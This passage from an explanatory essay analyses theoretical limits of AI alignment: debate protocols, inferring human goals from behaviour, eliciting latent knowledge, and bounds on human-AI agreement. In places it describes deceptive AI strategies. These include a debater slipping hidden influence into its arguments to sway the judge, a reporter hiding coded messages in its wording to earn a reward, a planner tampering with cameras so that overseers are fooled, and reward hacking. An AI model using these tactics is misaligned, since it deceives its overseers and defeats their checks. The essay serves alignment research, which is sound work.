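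In another respect, the theorem's standard is too low, because it ignores mistakes by human judges. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that must learn from a judge's verdicts. For any constant d above 1, they construct a learning problem where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. The learner's error rate may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts, however long training lasts, whereas in ordinary online learning it can approach the rate of wrong labels.

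Lechner and colleagues also construct cases where cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after a constant number of mistakes, but opposed debaters can't learn them. These are worst-case examples, so they don't predict what will happen in ordinary training. They show that checking a debate and learning from one are different problems, and the ρᵈ bound concerns only checking.

### Honest debates that serve another aim

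Even if a protocol used the resources the bound requires and always led to the right verdict, the debaters could still influence the judge in other ways. For example, if two systems debated whether a medicine is safe, the one defending the correct answer could choose true evidence that also improves the judge's opinion of a particular manufacturer.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this in a version of doubly-efficient debate, which has to tolerate small inaccuracies in Alice's probability estimates. They prove that she can use this tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question, and that the total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when each round conveys very little.

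The paper's partial remedy is to have the opposing debater look for persistent deviations across several rounds. This restricts the strategy the paper studies, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't prevent every kind of hidden influence. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that trained debaters behave this way. But it means a safety case can't rely on correct verdicts alone if the debaters might have aims of their own.

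### A verdict on debate

The lower bound shows that debate fails on one class of questions, those where every available argument is deep and fragile, the sub-claims are independent, and the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking. Within these limits, no change to the protocol can make those arguments easy to check. It is sensible for the protocol to reject such arguments and for people to avoid relying on debate for those questions.

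The claim that debate "cannot scale" is much stronger. It would require showing that, as AI systems become more capable, most of the questions people need to settle fall into this class, and that debaters can't find more stable arguments or use what they know about human judgement. Nobody has shown this. The falling success rates that Engels and colleagues found are a reason for concern, but they come from four games and may have other causes.

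There is also no good evidence that debate scales. The positive results come mainly from mathematics, code and puzzles, where researchers can check the answers, and from debates with little or no recursion. A more informative experiment would have debaters argue about hard research questions with known answers, in front of expert judges much weaker than the debaters. It would measure how often honest debaters can find a stable argument, and how often dishonest ones can win with an argument whose flaw nobody finds.

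## Learning human values and eliciting a model's knowledge: proposals ruled out one by one

The debate theorems treat the human answer as correct by definition. But people make mistakes, and an AI system that acts for someone has to distinguish that person's mistakes from their goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to identify those goals, and they prove part of the argument.

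### Four accounts of one person's choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns those numbers into choices and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the choices.

Suppose Dana eats in a canteen. When she orders a day ahead she picks fruit, and when she chooses at the counter she picks cake. At least four pairs of reward and planner fit:

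| Account | Reward | Planner | Best way to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Takes the higher reward when ordering ahead, and cake at the counter | Always serve fruit |
| Changing taste | 1 for fruit ahead and for cake at the counter, 0 otherwise | Always takes the higher reward | Serve what she picks now |
| No goals | 0 for everything | Takes fruit ahead and cake at the counter, whatever the reward | Anything will do |
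| Temptation reversed | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Takes the lower reward when ordering ahead, and cake at the counter | Always serve cake |

Watching Dana for longer doesn't show which account is right, because the argument assumes the system already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, since her reply is just more behaviour. If she says she regrets the cake, she is sincere according to the temptation account, but according to the changing-taste account she may just like saying it.

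Any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. A wrong guess can lead to a much worse result, because whatever the system does for the person, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Adding a preference for simplicity

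Researchers often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Their argument about length has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the behaviour itself.
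2. A few more instructions turn this behaviour into the no-goals account, by attaching a reward of 0, or into the changing-taste account, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. Both accounts are therefore within some small number of bits, c, of the shortest possible length.
3. For any pair, a few instructions reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner. So the right account and its reversal also differ in length by at most c bits.

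The value of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-symbol name, so the argument assumes a reasonable language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly.

A small difference in length can still matter a lot, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit halves an explanation's weight. A pair that is 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its weight. If the right pair were the shortest, simplicity could therefore still favour it over the no-goals account. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the right pair to be noticeably longer than the shortest one, which they only conjecture.

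Their evidence for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and may change their answers after hearing an argument or when the order of questions changes.

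This evidence shows that the right pair is complex, but the conjecture needs it to be more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and human behaviour is complex too. The same reasoning would count against preferring simple laws in physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that ever happens fits all the data. Yet physicists have done well with that preference.

The comparison with physics is imperfect, because physical theories divide naturally into laws and starting conditions, whereas the shortest program for predicting a person may have no part that corresponds to goals. Separating goals from mistakes would then require extra information about what counts as a mistake. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

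The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. The right account and its reversal have nearly the same length, and which is shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with Dana.

### Assumptions about rationality

The class here consists of methods that use only behaviour and simplicity. It excludes any method that makes a further assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

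A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Dana takes cake on 90 per cent of her visits to the counter, cake must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her there than fruit. This gives a definite answer, including its sign. But the assumption treats every regular mistake as a preference, so it would be wrong if the temptation account were right.

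Other researchers have assumed a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred its strength together with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention work that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit the data.

The argument shows that more observations can't replace or confirm the assumption of noisy rationality. Most methods in use in 2017 already made that assumption, which put them outside the class, so the argument doesn't show that they fail. People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An AI system with the same assumptions could presumably infer goals as well as people do, including in Dana's case.

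### What a model knows and what a person would believe

A similar ambiguity arises when people try to find out what an AI system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planning program picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine whatever really happens. The model's internal state may contain information about what really happens that the predicted footage doesn't show, and the problem is to extract it.

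In the standard example, a model called the predictor predicts camera footage of a vault with a diamond in it. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on questions whose answers they can work out themselves. They want it to become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's state implies about the vault, but it might become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

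| Case | Footage | Vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | Empty stand | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with faked footage | Diamond | Empty stand | No | Yes |

Training on the first two rows can't distinguish the two reporters. Adding the third row would make things worse, because the faked footage would also deceive the people who label the answers. As with Dana's choices, two explanations fit the same data, and simplicity may favour the wrong one, because a person's way of understanding a scene may be much easier for the reporter to reproduce than the predictor's.

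### Answering each strategy with a counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the 2021 report, which *ARC's first technical report* describes as part of a plan for solving alignment "in the worst case". Someone proposes a strategy for training the reporter, and a critic looks for a plausible predictor for which that training would produce a human simulator. If the critic finds one, the proposer has to change the strategy. A single plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy, even if it would work with most predictors.

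In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose strategies for eliciting a model's knowledge. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. None solved the problem, but a prize required only that a proposal survive the counterexamples already published.

**Requiring continuous answers.** Suppose the camera takes 300 frames a second, and a thief blocks its view by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and the thief halves the time on each new attempt. The ninth attempt takes 1/256 of a second, so at least one frame catches the screen going up. The tenth takes 1/512 of a second and can fit between two frames.

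What happens in the vault is almost the same both times, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The proposed strategy therefore penalises a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but may mean that the diamond is gone. With this predictor, a small change in state can abruptly change the direct translator's answer, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

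**Rewarding useful answers.** A direct translator's answers contain information about the vault that isn't in the footage. This strategy trains another AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good.

The reporter can earn this reward by hiding a code in its wording. If it can phrase each answer two ways, ten answers can carry any of 1,024 messages, whatever the answers mean. Proposers responded by restricting the wording and checking that answers to different questions were consistent.

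The Alignment Research Center then needed a more elaborate counterexample. The reporter might invent a consistent story that fits the footage and hide the code in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would deal with that example, but a story about possible tampering also has many uncheckable details. The organisation conceded that hiding a code this way might not always be computationally feasible. It called the counterexample a substantive additional pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that it could not rule out without it.

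These counterexamples informally describe how training could go wrong, so they are weaker than lower bounds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

This class includes ordinary training on ratings of a model's answers, but not the contest proposals that penalise a reporter for how it uses the predictor's internal state, because those depend on more than behaviour. Since the theorem is only about producing honest agents with certainty, it leaves open whether behavioural training usually produces them, which matters to a developer who can tolerate a low failure rate.

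### Bounds on reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first version 2025) makes the broader claim that its lower bounds establish "rigorous limits to alignment itself, not merely to particular methods".

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives, such as how harmless a reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. For each objective, the world can be in one of D states, and each agent starts with its own beliefs about which states are likely. The number ν measures how far apart those beliefs are. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε.

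Three of the bounds are on the number of bits the agents have to exchange. The last column ignores constant factors and is for one person and one AI system with two objectives, where ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.1. In this example, the state of the world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, so D is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

| Protocols covered | Bits grow at least like | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) | 53 |
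| Smooth: the agents' final beliefs stay close enough relative to ν | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 54 |
| Those that first build shared beliefs in a prescribed way, with a limit on how informative each message is | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | about 10³⁰ |

The bound for all protocols is small. For 1,000 objectives and ten agents, it is about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. It is prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list, but the theorem shows only that some sets of objectives need this many bits. If most human values follow from a smaller number of principles, stating those principles may take far fewer bits.

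The enormous number in the last row depends on the limit on messages. A message of b bits can be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β. If β is 3, a one-bit message can be at most three times as likely when the diamond is missing as when it is safe. No message can rule out a state, so the class excludes a reliable report that the vault is empty. Nayebi argues that agents usually change their beliefs gradually, which may be true of vague judgements but is less true of plain facts.

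Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, and the number of messages it needs grows in proportion to D. The bound for all protocols doesn't contain D, so it leaves open whether a protocol without the limit on messages could avoid this growth.

Another bound covers agents that learn about one another's beliefs by drawing random samples. If their beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, they may need about a billion samples before they exchange any messages. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. But Nayebi also recommends deliberately searching for dangerous cases, which does not rely on random samples.

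All these bounds also rest on a definition of alignment as agreement. A system that lets people stop and correct it, a property known as corrigibility, could be safe while disagreeing with them about many states of the world. Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a small set of values that avoids the problem of too many objectives. The bounds therefore limit alignment only if alignment means agreement on a long list of objectives.

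### Inferring difficulty from repeated failure

Armstrong and Mindermann count past failures as evidence, "though not a proof", that inferring goals from behaviour is hard. They point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that derives a person's goals from what the person does.

How much such a record shows depends on how varied the attempts were. Suppose eliciting latent knowledge were easy enough that each independent proposal had a 5 per cent chance of working. If all 197 proposals were independent, the chance that every one would fail is about one in 24,000, so their failure would be very strong evidence that the problem is harder than that. But the Alignment Research Center describes only nine main strategies. If the proposals amounted to nine independent attempts, all of them would fail 63 per cent of the time, and their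 failure would be very little evidence of difficulty. The organisation also remarks that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and that they converged more than it had expected.

Even nine may be too many to count as independent failures. Several of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. If this is false for real predictors, several of the failed strategies might work after all. If it is true, they fail for the same reason, so the later failures add little to the likelihood ratio from the first.

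The worst-case standard weakens the evidence further. A strategy that worked with 99 predictors out of 100 would still be rejected if the hundredth were plausible. Critics could therefore reject every proposal even if the problem were easy in practice, much as they could reject SAT solvers by pointing to pigeonhole formulas.

Many more people took part in the long search for a rule about human goals, but they mostly looked for a short, explicit one. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that buyers are rational. Philosophers have suggested methods such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two fit together, but none is precise enough to run as a program. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote in 2017 that the use of machine learning for this purpose had only just begun. This record is good evidence that no short, explicit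 rule exists, but much weaker evidence about whether large models could succeed by learning from data and starting with some assumption about rationality.

### What the failures ruled out

The Alignment Research Center's account of the contest also supports a more hopeful reading, in which each failure narrows the search. Simple strategies failed for simple reasons, but counterexamples to the better ones needed stronger assumptions. One prize-winning proposal compresses the predictor's state so that the reporter can answer questions but can't tell what a person would believe. The counterexample needs an efficient way to summarise every world that fits the footage. The organisation wasn't sure that this is computationally feasible, and thought the proposal would make a dishonest reporter's task harder. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise see "no reason for despair" about value learning, because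 a large space remains between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity.

This reading also has a sampling problem. The contest mainly narrowed the search among ways of training a reporter, because the problem's rules excluded some other methods. For example, when some entrants proposed adding cameras or making them harder to tamper with, the Alignment Research Center answered that it is generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. It had counterexamples to some of these proposals, but a developer with a real vault might still reasonably start with better cameras.

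Others proposed training the reporter in simulations, where the right answers are always available. The organisation objected that sufficiently realistic simulations are too hard to build and that honesty in a simulation might not carry over to the real world. This judgement about difficulty and generalisation could change for narrow tasks that are easy to simulate.

The failures are most useful where they share a cause that researchers can test. Researchers could train predictors on scenes whose true state they know, including scenes with faked footage. They could then train reporters using each strategy, only on the cases that people can judge, and count how often the result is a direct translator. If every strategy produced some human simulators, and produced them more often as predictors improved, that would be better evidence of difficulty than many more counterexamples. If some strategy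 usually produced direct translators, researchers could use its known counterexample to choose which kinds of predictor to test next.
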